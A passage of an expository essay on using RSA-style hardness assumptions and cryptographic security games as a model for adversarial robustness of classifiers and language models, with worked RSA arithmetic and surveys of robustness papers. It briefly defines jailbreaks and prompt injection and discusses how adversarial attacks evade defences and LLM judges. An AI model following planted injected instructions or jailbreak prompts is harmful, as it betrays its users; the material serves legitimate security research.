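# RSA-style hardness as a model for securing AI systems against adversarial inputs

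## How RSA turned a conjecture about numbers into a security guarantee

RSA is a public-key cryptosystem. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps a second key private to decrypt them. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced RSA in 1977, and it is still widely used. Its security depends on the unproven conjecture that, although two large primes are easy to multiply, recovering them from their product takes far too long to be worth trying.

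A machine learning model that labels photographs almost perfectly in testing can fail on one that someone has altered to fool it. When developers say a model resists such attacks, they usually mean it survived the ones they tried. Cryptographers defend some ciphers the same way, but they had better support for RSA, namely an argument tying its security to factoring large numbers, a problem already famous for its difficulty. To tell whether a claim about a trained model could have similar support, we first need to look at what supports the claim about RSA.

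### A use for number theory

Number theory, the study of whole numbers, had a reputation for being useless, and some mathematicians were glad of that. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, written early in the Second World War, the English number theorist G. H. Hardy (1940) took comfort in the thought that "real" mathematics has no effects on war. He knew of no "warlike purpose to be served by the theory of numbers or relativity" and thought it very unlikely that anyone would find one for many years.

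Number theory took about thirty years to find a use, and that use was military. In the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to manage the vast number of secret keys their communications needed. Sender and receiver had to share a key before they could exchange a secret message, so someone had to deliver it. James Ellis, who worked for the communications-security arm of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought this was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report on secure speech, whose unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear speech buried in noise, but the receiver could subtract the noise, having made it. The two people don't need to share a key, because the receiver takes part in the encryption.

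Ellis proved in 1970 that written messages could work the same way in principle, using look-up tables far too large to build. He left the practical version to colleagues, citing "the weakness of my number theory". Clifford Cocks described one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The receiver multiplies two primes and sends the product N to the sender, who raises the message to the power N and transmits the remainder after dividing by N. This is RSA with the encryption exponent fixed at N. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* (US National Security Agency, 2021) attributes the factoring scheme to Ellis, but Ellis himself credited Cocks, and Cocks's note of November 1973 confirms this.

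Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, knew nothing of the earlier work at GCHQ, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. They started from the needs of commerce. A network of n people contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so 1,000 people need 499,500 shared keys for every pair to talk privately, and a business cannot wait for a courier to deliver a key before it first talks to a new customer. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) proposed splitting the key in two, so that each user publishes an encrypting key in a public directory and keeps the decrypting key secret. It also gave a method for two strangers to agree on a shared key over an open line, which Malcolm Williamson had already found at GCHQ. Diffie and Hellman specified what a public-key cryptosystem had to do, but they had no satisfactory example of one.

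Number theory also has practical uses outside cryptography. In 1960, Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon introduced the error-correcting code that lets a CD player read past a scratch, as the Mathematical Association of America recounts in *"Pure" Math Finds Digital Age Application*. Schroeder's *Number theory* (1989) adds applications to pictures sent from spacecraft, radar camouflage and concert hall ceilings. Error correction has a firmer guarantee than encryption. The Hamming code that Schroeder describes adds three check bits to four bits of data, and it is a theorem that the receiver can then repair any single flipped bit among the seven, whether the flip was accidental or deliberate.

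Public-key encryption cannot be proven secure against an attacker with unlimited time. As Diffie and Hellman pointed out, the public key determines the private one, so such an attacker could try every candidate until they found the private key. The defender can only hope to make the search require too much computation to be practical.

### One-way functions and trapdoors

Diffie and Hellman turned this hope into a definition. A function f is a *one-way function* if f(x) is easy to compute from x, but finding any x with f(x) = y is computationally infeasible for almost every value y. Such an x exists, and an attacker could easily check a candidate by computing f(x), but has no fast way to find one that works.

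The modern definition replaces "infeasible" with a condition precise enough to use in proofs. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) give it in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of an MIT course. An inverting algorithm receives f(x) for a random n-bit string x, and succeeds if it returns x or any other input with the same output. The function f is one-way if some polynomial-time algorithm computes it, but every polynomial-time inverting algorithm succeeds with only negligible probability. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

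Proving that a function is one-way would require ruling out every efficient algorithm for inverting it, including those nobody has thought of yet, so cryptographers assume that particular functions are one-way. This is a *hardness assumption*, an unproved statement that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem with more than negligible probability. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan explain that if one-way functions exist, so do generators whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Cryptographers can use these generators to build secret-key encryption and message authentication codes.

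A one-way function alone is not enough for public-key encryption, because the intended reader could not invert it any more easily than an eavesdropper could. Public-key encryption needs a *trapdoor function*, a one-way function that is easy to invert for anyone who holds a certain secret. Diffie and Hellman compared the secret to the combination of a lock. Someone who knows the combination can open the lock in seconds, a skilled locksmith needs hours, and an owner who forgets it has no advantage over anyone else.

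### RSA with small numbers

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman provided the missing example in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, published in a journal in February 1978. The numbers below come from a Cornell College course notebook and are small enough to check with a pocket calculator.

| Quantity | How the receiver gets it | Value | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | two primes chosen at random | 61 and 53 | no |
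| n | p × q | 3233 | yes |
| φ(n) | (p − 1) × (q − 1) | 3120 | no |
| e | any number sharing no factor with φ(n) | 17 | yes |
| d | the number for which e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by φ(n) | 2753 | no |

φ(n) counts the whole numbers below n that share no factor greater than 1 with it. Given φ(n), the receiver finds d almost instantly with a version of Euclid's method for greatest common divisors. If φ(n) is 3120 and the public exponent is 17, then d is 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1.

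Suppose the message is the number 65. To encrypt it, the sender raises it to the 17th power and keeps the remainder on division by 3233. The sender can avoid computing the full power by squaring repeatedly and taking the remainder each time. The first squaring gives 992, and the next three give 1232, 1547 and 789, the last of which is the remainder of 65¹⁶. Multiplying 789 by 65 gives 51,285, whose remainder, 2790, is the ciphertext.

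The receiver raises 2790 to the power 2753, again keeping only remainders, and gets 65 back. The same trick reduces this to eleven squarings and four other multiplications. Decryption recovers the message because, by Euler's theorem, if M shares no factor with n, then M raised to the power φ(n), here 3120, leaves remainder 1. Encrypting and then decrypting raises M to the power 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1. Each of the fifteen 3120th powers contributes a factor of 1, so only M is left. Rivest and colleagues showed that the result also holds for the few messages that do share a factor with n.

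The trapdoor is the pair of primes, 61 and 53. Everyone can see the public key, 3233 and 17, but the obvious way to compute the private exponent, 2753, uses 3120, and the obvious way to compute 3120 uses the two primes. Numbers this small offer no protection, since anyone who divides 3233 by the primes in order will reach 53 on the sixteenth try. Rivest and colleagues recommended an n of 200 digits, for which the same procedure would take something like 10⁹⁷ divisions, and even the best factoring method they knew would have needed billions of years.

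### What nobody has proved

That last figure was an estimate for the best *known* method. Rivest and colleagues acknowledged that factoring is "not provably difficult", but mathematicians, including Fermat and Legendre, had worked on the problem for three hundred years, and no one had found an algorithm that could handle 200-digit numbers. Rivest and colleagues concluded that these earlier efforts had already "partially" certified their system. The three centuries probably count for less than they seem to, since Fermat had no computer and no reason to care about 200-digit numbers. Still, this evidence differed from what ciphers ordinarily relied on. The US government's new Data Encryption Standard, a secret-key cipher designed at IBM, was trusted because IBM's own staff had spent seventeen person-years failing to break it, whereas RSA could draw on the failures of people who had never heard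 of it.

It also differed from what cryptographers had once accepted as mathematical proof. Diffie and Hellman recalled that cryptographers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries defended their ciphers by pointing to the astronomical number of possible keys. Opponents broke the ciphers anyway, without trying the keys one at a time. Cryptographers lost faith in mathematical proofs and instead judged ciphers by whether they withstood attack. An argument based on the difficulty of factoring avoids the old mistake only to the extent that people have searched hard for faster ways to factor.

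RSA's security still rests on an unproven conjecture. Schroeder saw no prospect of ruling out a fast factoring algorithm and called this the "Achilles heel" of public-key cryptography. Steve Weis, a software engineer with a doctorate in cryptography, said in *Why do we think anything is secure, with Steve Weis*, a 2023 episode of the podcast *Security Cryptography Whatever*, that the case for believing such problems are hard is essentially that "smart people have worked on this for a long time". He said that if someone produced a fast algorithm tomorrow, users would have to throw RSA out.

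A second gap, which is easier to miss, is that RSA might be insecure even if factoring is hard. Rivest and colleagues could rule this out for some lines of attack. Suppose an attacker learns φ(n) without factoring n. The sum p + q always equals n − φ(n) + 1, which in the small example is 3233 − 3120 + 1 = 114. The square of the difference between p and q is the square of their sum minus 4n. Here that is 114² − 4 × 3233 = 64, so p and q differ by 8 and must be 61 and 53. Anyone who can compute φ(n) can therefore factor n with a few lines of arithmetic, so if factoring is hard, computing φ(n) must be hard too. A similar argument, using a result of Gary Miller's, covers an attacker who finds the private exponent d.

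An eavesdropper needs neither if they can recover 65 directly from 2790 by extracting a 17th root modulo 3233. Rivest and colleagues conjectured that any general method for doing so would yield an efficient way to factor, but acknowledged that they could not prove it. The conjecture remains open, so RSA could in principle be broken even if factoring stayed hard. People often talk as if it were settled, as Weis did in passing in the same episode before wondering whether he had it backwards.

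RSA's security guarantee is conditional. If extracting e-th roots modulo n is hard for randomly chosen messages and large n, an eavesdropper cannot recover a random message. Root extraction is conjectured to be as hard as factoring, and factoring is conjectured to be hard, but neither has been proved. RSA's users had to accept both conjectures, but they knew precisely which assumptions their security depended on.

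### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

A classifier is a function that assigns labels to inputs. An image classifier's input is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, so a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A *learned* classifier has many adjustable parameters, often millions. A training algorithm, rather than a person writing rules, sets these parameters by going through labelled examples and adjusting them to bring the classifier's outputs closer to the correct labels. In Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan's notation, the aim is a function h with a small probability that h(x) ≠ y when the input x and its correct label y come from some distribution D.

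That is a guarantee about an average. The lecture gives the example of a patient who wants to know whether a model is right about one file, even though the model may be right 99 per cent of the time on medical benchmarks. Attackers make this problem much worse, because they do not draw their inputs from D. An *adversarial input* is an input chosen or altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. In the standard image example, the attacker changes a photograph's pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier's label changes from, say, "stop sign" to "speed limit". High accuracy does not prevent this. A classifier could be right on 99 per cent of natural photographs and still misclassify some near-copy of every one of them, since the altered copies would almost never turn up in a random sample.

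Adversarial inputs to language models include jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow it as if it came from the user.

How hard these are to find depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with *white-box* access has the model, including all its parameters, and can study it in private. An attacker with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, like a customer of an online service.

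Diffie and Hellman assumed that an opponent knows the general system, because anyone who obtains a device can study it, and that only the key is secret. RSA makes even the encryption key public. The receiver keeps secret only a pair of primes and the private values derived from them, and can generate these in minutes and replace them at will. An ordinary classifier has no such small secret. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model that its owner knows. With black-box access, the secret is the entire model, which is expensive to replace, and every answer reveals something about it.

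### The cryptographer's recipe

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan began their 2026 course by proposing that machine learning adopt cryptography's method for building trust. The first step is to define what the system should do for its honest users. The second is to model the adversary, including what it knows, what it can do, and how much computing time it has. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan advise assuming that the adversary's time is limited but preparing for the worst strategy it could adopt. The third step is to define what it would mean for a solution to be secure against that adversary. The last two are to build the solution and to prove that it meets the definition if a stated assumption holds. That assumption can be computational hardness, but the lecture also lists the assumptions that not all the participants in a protocol collude, that a physical device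 behaves as expected, and that a piece of hardware is trustworthy.

This approach is attractive because it offers what the lecture calls a win-win, or, as the cryptographer Silvio Micali put it, "Either way, science wins". Given the proof, either the system is secure or somebody has made a discovery by breaking the assumption.

How much a break would teach us depends on the assumption, as plain RSA shows. If we assume that extracting roots modulo n is hard, the proof that an eavesdropper cannot recover a random message takes one line, because recovering the message is extracting a root. A break would show that the assumption was false but might show little else. If security could be proved from the hardness of factoring, a break would yield an efficient factoring algorithm, which would be a major discovery, but Rivest and colleagues could not find such a proof. With classifiers, it is even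 more tempting to assume what one wants to prove. Anyone can assume that no efficient algorithm finds adversarial inputs for a particular model and deduce that the model is secure, but they learn nothing by doing so. The approach is useful when the assumption concerns a problem that people had reason to attack before the system existed and will keep attacking for reasons unrelated to it.

The same steps can also lead to a proof that, under some assumption, *every* solution is insecure. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan consider such a proof useful because designers then know to settle for a weaker definition of security or a weaker adversary, or to look for a different assumption. They also warn their students not to expect cryptographic methods to transfer smoothly to machine learning. Cryptography uses exact arithmetic over finite sets of numbers and usually moves from theory to practice, while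 machine learning uses real numbers and its practitioners try things and keep what works. The lecturers promise new hard problems and new tools in the course, and they say the field needs new ideas.

The following sections take these steps in order, starting with what counts as a successful attack. They then describe how cryptographers, once they have a proof, set a safety margin, invite others to break the system, and prepare for someone to succeed.

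## Step one: state what counts as a successful attack

A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Diffie and Hellman proposed the idea in 1976, and RSA offered a way to do it, since its private exponent can be used for signing as well as decrypting. For years afterwards, cryptographers called signature schemes "secure" without specifying against what. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest were not surprised that unforeseen attacks later broke such schemes, and in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988) they set out to define what counts as an attack and as a break.

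### Forging a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues defined the attacker's resources separately from its goal. The weakest attacker has only the public key. A stronger one has also seen some genuine signatures. The strongest can ask the signer to sign any messages it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. This level of access is realistic. A notary public, for example, signs more or less whatever clients bring in.

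The worst outcome for the signer is that the attacker recovers the private key. Finding another way to sign every message is nearly as bad, and being able to sign one particular message is less bad. The mildest break is an *existential forgery*, a valid signature on some new message, even gibberish.

The strictest definition assumes the strongest attacker and counts even the mildest break as a success. Cryptographers state it as a *security game*. The signer generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker requests signatures on messages of its choice, then submits a message and a signature. It wins if the signature is valid under the public key and the signer never signed that message. The scheme is secure if every polynomial-time attacker has only a negligible probability of winning.

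The same scheme can be secure under one set of rules and insecure under another. Michael Rabin proposed a signature scheme in 1979 in which forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring, provided the attacker cannot choose which messages the signer signs. An attacker who can choose them may recover the private key. Plain RSA signatures also fail the strictest definition, because multiplying the signatures on two messages gives a valid signature on their product. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a scheme in which forgery is as hard as factoring even when the attacker chooses the messages, which some cryptographers had concluded was impossible.

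The definition is deliberately strict. It counts a forged signature on gibberish as a break, even though that might be only a minor nuisance, so a scheme that meets the definition also rules out anything worse.

### What the attacker knows

The forgery game hides only the private key from the attacker. This rule goes back at least to 1883, long before public-key cryptography, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023) explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that in the modern version, security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas also draws a more general lesson, that any secret is a potential source of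 failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, applies the principle to classifiers. A designer may keep a small amount of information secret, provided that the designer can replace it efficiently after a leak and that an attacker learns nothing about it by querying the system. The secret can be random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input, but not a fixed random vector that it adds to every output, because the outputs would reveal the vector.

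A model's parameters fail both tests because they are hard to replace and every answer partly exposes them, so some researchers have tried adding a real key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defence in which the attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the outputs, but cannot access a block that depends on a secret key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before it reaches the model. The model's owner can change the key only by retraining the model. Establishing that a key stays secret is also harder than assuming it. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) proposes another defence of this kind and acknowledges that carefully designed adaptive attacks can get past an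 earlier one.

Keeping the system itself secret can still help a little. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much it helps against attackers who cannot study the target model. These attackers prepare altered images against a substitute model and hope the images also fool the target. Across nine attacks and 181 image models, attackers generally did better when both the substitute and the target had defences against adversarial inputs, or neither did. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, undefended targets mislabelled 77 per cent of images on average when the substitute was also undefended, and at most 28 per cent when the substitute was defended. Against defended targets, switching to a defended substitute raised the average error from 15 per cent to between 19 and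 21 per cent.

A defender might therefore gain by concealing whether its model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to compare a defender who conceals this with one who announces it. Announcing it helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. In one case on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the defender who conceals does best by randomly using an undefended model 21.5 per cent of the time. The error rate is then 36.07 per cent, compared with 36.41 per cent for a defender who announces a defended model.

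Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but the example challenges Kerckhoffs's principle less than it seems to. At those odds, both substitutes work equally well for the attacker, so the defender could publish the odds and lose nothing, as long as nobody learned which model it had drawn. The draw is the key, and everything else can be public. But this key reduces the error rate by only a third of a percentage point, whereas an RSA key determines whether someone can read every message or none.

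### The same game for a classifier

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines a security game for classifiers, modeled on the forgery game. A challenger, who stands in for the defender, draws training examples from a distribution D and runs a learning algorithm L on them to get a classifier h. The challenger then draws a fresh input x with its correct label y and gives both to the attacker.

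The attacker has black-box access to h, which cryptographers call *oracle access*, and can draw more examples from D. It then submits an input x′. It wins if x′ differs from x in at most b positions and h gives x′ any label other than the correct label, y.

Garg and colleagues also let the classifier output a special symbol, ⋆, to report suspected tampering. If an altered input gets this response, the attack has failed. But if the attacker returns x unchanged, ⋆ counts as an error, so a classifier cannot score well by outputting ⋆ for every input.

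| | Signature forgery | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|
| The defender prepares | a public key and a private key | a classifier h, trained on random examples |
| The attacker receives | the public key | a fresh input x and its label y |
| The attacker can request | signatures on messages of its choice | h's answers to inputs of its choice, and more examples |
| The attacker submits | a new message and a signature | an altered input x′, at most b changes away from x |
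| The attacker wins if | the signature passes the public check | h(x′) is neither y nor ⋆ |

The *adversarial risk* of the learning algorithm is the success rate of the best attacker:

AdvRisk(L, 𝒜) = sup { Pr[A wins] : A ∈ 𝒜 }

Here 𝒜 is the set of attackers under consideration, and A is any one of them. Pr[A wins] is the probability that A wins the game, taken over the random draws of the training examples and the test example and any random choices that L and A make. The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that none of these probabilities exceeds.

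The meaning of the formula depends on which attackers 𝒜 contains. If the only attacker in 𝒜 always returns x unchanged, the adversarial risk is the ordinary error rate. If 𝒜 contains every attacker limited to b changes, however much computing power they have, a low risk means that adversarial inputs are absent or rare, which is called *information-theoretic robustness*.

If the attackers also have limited computation, a low risk means only that they cannot find adversarial inputs efficiently. Garg and colleagues say that a classifier has computational risk at most R if every polynomial-size attacker wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount. This *computational robustness* is closer to RSA's guarantee, which also holds only against attackers with limited time. Garg and colleagues proved that a classifier can be robust against computationally limited attackers without being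 robust against unlimited ones. Their example, described in step three, is a classifier built from digital signatures.

If the challenger can draw examples and train the classifier in polynomial time, a false claim of robustness is also easy to expose. Anyone who claims to have an attack can demonstrate it by playing the game repeatedly and winning noticeably more often than R. The game gives the attacker only h's answers, which is less than Kerckhoffs's principle would, but Garg and colleagues point out that a stricter version could give the attacker the model itself.

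### What distance leaves out

The robustness game compares h(x′) with y, the correct label of the *original* input. Users care about whether h(x′) is correct for x′. The two criteria are equivalent only if no change the attacker is allowed to make alters the correct label.

The definition must limit how much an attacker can change the input. Otherwise, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and "fool" every good classifier, because a good classifier should change its answer. For images, the limit should ideally allow exactly those changes that people would not notice or would not think important, but nobody knows how to specify them precisely. Researchers usually limit the distance between the original and changed pixel values instead. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.

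Very different changes to a picture can have the same L2 distortion. Carlini's slides for a 2019 talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with an original picture and two altered versions, both labelled with an L2 distortion of 75. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, raising every value by a little over 0.19 produces an L2 distance of about 75. So does painting a black square 43 pixels wide over a white part of the picture. The first change only brightens the scene, but the second could cover the white sailing boat that was the subject of the picture.

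Distance can also exaggerate a change. Shifting a photograph slightly to one side, or rotating it by a degree, can alter many pixel values without anyone noticing. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) argues that no single measure captures all the changes people would overlook, so a designer may not know which one the attacker will work within. The paper proves that not knowing this can leave a model open to attack. In a simplified version of its example, each input contains three copies of its label, encrypted under different keys, and the attacker can alter one copy. The keys are so large that a small model has room for only one. If the designer knows which copy the attacker can alter, the model can store the key to one of the others and always answer correctly. If the attacker chooses after training, it can alter the one copy the model can read. A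 model large enough to hold all three keys would be safe in both cases, because it could take a majority vote.

The example is artificial and shows only that such problems exist. But a developer is in a similar position if they train a model to resist small L∞ changes and an attacker then rotates the image.

In some applications, the distance between the original input and the altered one doesn't matter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where attackers can rewrite a malicious program as much as they like, as long as it still does its damage. At least in that case, an investigator can often run the program to find out what it does.

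### Who decides the right answer

No such test exists for the true label of a photograph. Garg and colleagues discuss two other definitions of a win, both using a function c that returns the true label of any input. In one, the attacker wins if h(x′) differs from c(x′). The other also requires that c(x′) equal c(x), meaning the change preserved the true label. They note that both agree with their own definition for images and speech, provided small changes don't alter the true label. That condition is in doubt when the distance measure doesn't match what people see. Nobody can check it by computing c, because c is human judgement, and a program that computed it reliably would already be the robust classifier that researchers want. David Evans (2018), a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, surveyed the prevailing definitions of adversarial examples in a keynote. He argued that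 they were unlikely to be the right ones and asked whether they were misleading researchers.

Success is even harder to define for attacks on language models, because "harmful" output has no formal definition, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, whereas almost everyone would agree on the label for a photograph of a stop sign. Early studies of jailbreaks searched the model's output for particular phrases. Researchers now commonly ask a second language model to judge whether the output is harmful, which Rando and colleagues consider circular. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a near-perfect score while missing everything the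 judge misses. People without expertise also struggle, for instance to judge whether bomb-making instructions would work.

For language models, there is also no obvious limit on the inputs an attacker may use. In the image game, the attacker starts from a particular photograph and must stay close to it. A developer wants a language model never to produce certain outputs, whatever the prompt, so there is no original text to stay close to. But counting every prompt as a valid attack is unsatisfactory, because a user who gets a model to repeat a harmful passage they supplied has hardly found a weakness.

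Success is sometimes easier to define for prompt injection. The attacker often wants a specific action, such as sending an email without authorisation, and a simulated environment can record whether the model took it. That defines a successful attack, but the attacker can still write almost anything in the material the model reads.

### "Crypto pre-Shannon"

In his 2019 slides, Carlini asked whether work on adversarial inputs had reached the stage cryptography reached in the 1990s, and he thought perhaps not. One of his two reasons was a comparison between fields that he credited to Evans. Cryptographers expect an attack to succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ and consider the system broken if someone achieves 2⁻¹²⁷. In computer systems security, the corresponding figures are 2⁻³² and 2⁻²⁰. In machine learning they are 2⁻¹ and 2⁰, which means a defence that already fails half the time is considered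 broken only when an attack succeeds every time.

His other reason was the distorted pictures, which led directly to his verdict, "We are crypto pre-Shannon". He made the same claim two years later. In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini added another reason, which is that models also cope badly with changes in their data that no attacker caused.

The verdict is a little unfair to Garg and colleagues, whose definition is as precise as cryptography requires. But it is right that this precision is limited, because the definition works for any distance measure and does not establish which one matches human judgement. Shannon did not have this problem, because whether an eavesdropper has recovered a message does not depend on how anyone perceives it.

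Even a mathematical proof of robustness has this problem. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance of a particular input alters the model's answer, and step five explains how researchers compute one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users are likely to read too much into such proofs. A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer may be wrong. If an attacker has already altered an image so that the model mislabels it, the altered image can still get a certificate for the wrong label. In the paper's extreme example, a classifier assigns every input to the same class, so every input gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. Researchers can check answers against known labels in experiments, but the operator of a deployed model usually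 cannot.

A certificate's guarantee also depends on the distance measure it uses. Cullen and colleagues' formula for converting between measures implies that an L2 certificate of radius r guarantees protection against L∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so an L2 certificate of radius 1 covers changing every pixel value at once by only 0.0026, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary 256-level image, and about a sixth of what Fenaux and colleagues allowed their attackers on ImageNet.

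Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security, but they worry that a word like "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. The comparison with signatures supports this worry. The forgery game counts even harmless forgeries as breaks, so a proof of security covers more than most users need. A proof in the pixel-distance game covers less than they need, because the game leaves out rotations, large but innocent-looking changes, and much else that a real attacker might try.

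### What a narrow definition is good for

A narrow definition still supports exact claims. A single counterexample can refute "No change of up to 4/255 in any pixel value alters this model's label for this photograph", whereas "This model is robust" is too vague to refute. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues make this point about threat models in general, and they expect attackers to keep to the stated threat model too. If a designer claims resistance to L2 changes of up to 1.5, someone who fools the model with a change that is small in L∞ but larger than 1.5 in L2 has learned something useful about the model but has not broken the defence.

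They admit that distance-limited attacks are a poor match for real threats, but argue for studying them because a model that cannot withstand even these will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. The test is therefore much better at exposing weak models than at showing that a model is safe.

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, reach a similar conclusion about language models. They think real attacks are worth demonstrating even when nobody can define the harm precisely, but they want researchers seeking scientific understanding to study well-defined sub-problems. One example they give is jailbreaks in which the attacker can add only a fixed-length prefix. This restriction is as artificial as a limit on pixel changes, but it would let researchers compare defences and tell whether they were improving. They expect even these problems to be difficult, since defending against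 small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

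## Step two: name the hard problem

A designer who has defined a break still needs a reason to believe that attackers cannot achieve one. Cryptographers usually rely on the hardness of a mathematical problem, which helps only if that hardness deserves more trust than the system built on it. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, warn that security proofs are "only as good as the assumptions they are based on".

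Moni Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) illustrates the danger with an imaginary cryptographer, Alice, who has invented a signature scheme with very short keys. When her colleague Bob asks what she is assuming, Alice says that the scheme uses a new trapdoor function and a new hash function (which condenses a message to a short string), and that she assumes nobody who has seen many signatures can produce another. Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure. A developer who simply assumes that nobody can find adversarial inputs for their model is making the same kind of assumption.

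### What makes an assumption worth trusting

The assumption that factoring is hard can be stated without referring to a cryptosystem. If two n-bit primes are chosen at random and multiplied, no algorithm that runs for at most t steps can recover them from the product with probability greater than ε.

It is also easy to test. Naor wanted assumptions that anyone could refute by solving a published challenge. The designer posts a random instance and need not do anything more. If the assumption is false, someone should be able to solve the instance, and everyone else should be able to check the solution quickly, as they can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors.

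Posting a single modulus is not an adequate test of the assumption when ε is tiny. A method that factors one modulus in a million would refute the assumption for any smaller ε, but it would almost certainly fail on the one the designer posted. In Naor's remedy, the designer posts a hash function and a short string, and the solver may submit any two primes of the right size whose product hashes to that string. Enough moduli qualify that a few are likely to be weak. This doesn't work for the RSA problem, because a root, unlike a pair of factors, doesn't prove that the modulus has the right form. The solver could choose a prime modulus, for which extracting roots is easy. The designer therefore has to post a list of about 1/ε moduli instead.

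Naor graded assumptions by how much work it takes to check a refutation.

| Assumption | How someone could refute it | Naor's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | solve one short challenge | efficiently falsifiable |
| Extracting e-th roots modulo n is hard | solve any challenge on a long list | falsifiable |
| Nobody can find a new pair of numbers whose e-th powers differ by a given amount, even after seeing many such pairs | supply a program, which the checker has to run | somewhat falsifiable |
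| Anyone who produces a certain pair of powers must know the exponent behind them | no clear way | none of these |

Claims of robustness meet this standard well. If a developer publishes a model and a photograph, anyone can submit an altered copy of the photograph, and anyone else can run the model to see whether the label changed. Classifiers fare worse on cryptographers' other requirements.

One requirement is that the problem be hard on average. A problem with only a few hard instances is useless for generating keys, because each new key needs its own hard instance. In the 2023 episode of *Security Cryptography Whatever*, Weis explained that cryptographers chose problems like factoring because hard instances are easy to find. Most random RSA moduli, for example, seem hard to factor.

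For root extraction, an argument connects the average instance to the worst one. Suppose someone can extract 17th roots modulo 3233 for only one number in a hundred, and 2790, the ciphertext in the earlier example, is not one of them. They pick a random number, say 2, and raise it to the 17th power, which gives remainder 1752. Multiplying 2790 by 1752 gives remainder 3017. If they can extract the root of 3017, they get 130, and dividing by 2 gives the message, 65. If they can't, they try another random number, and they should succeed after about a hundred attempts. So if extracting roots modulo n is hard for even one number, no fast method can work for a noticeable share of them. Cryptographers call such a problem *random self-reducible*. The argument applies only within one modulus, because nobody knows how to convert a given modulus into random others, so RSA's users still have to assume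 that random moduli are hard.

A newer problem, learning with errors, has a stronger guarantee of this kind. The task is to find a secret list of numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan explain in their lecture that solving random instances is as hard as approximating the length of the shortest vector in any lattice, even the hardest one. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

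Cryptographers also want to generate hard instances together with their solutions, as RSA's users do when they multiply two random primes.

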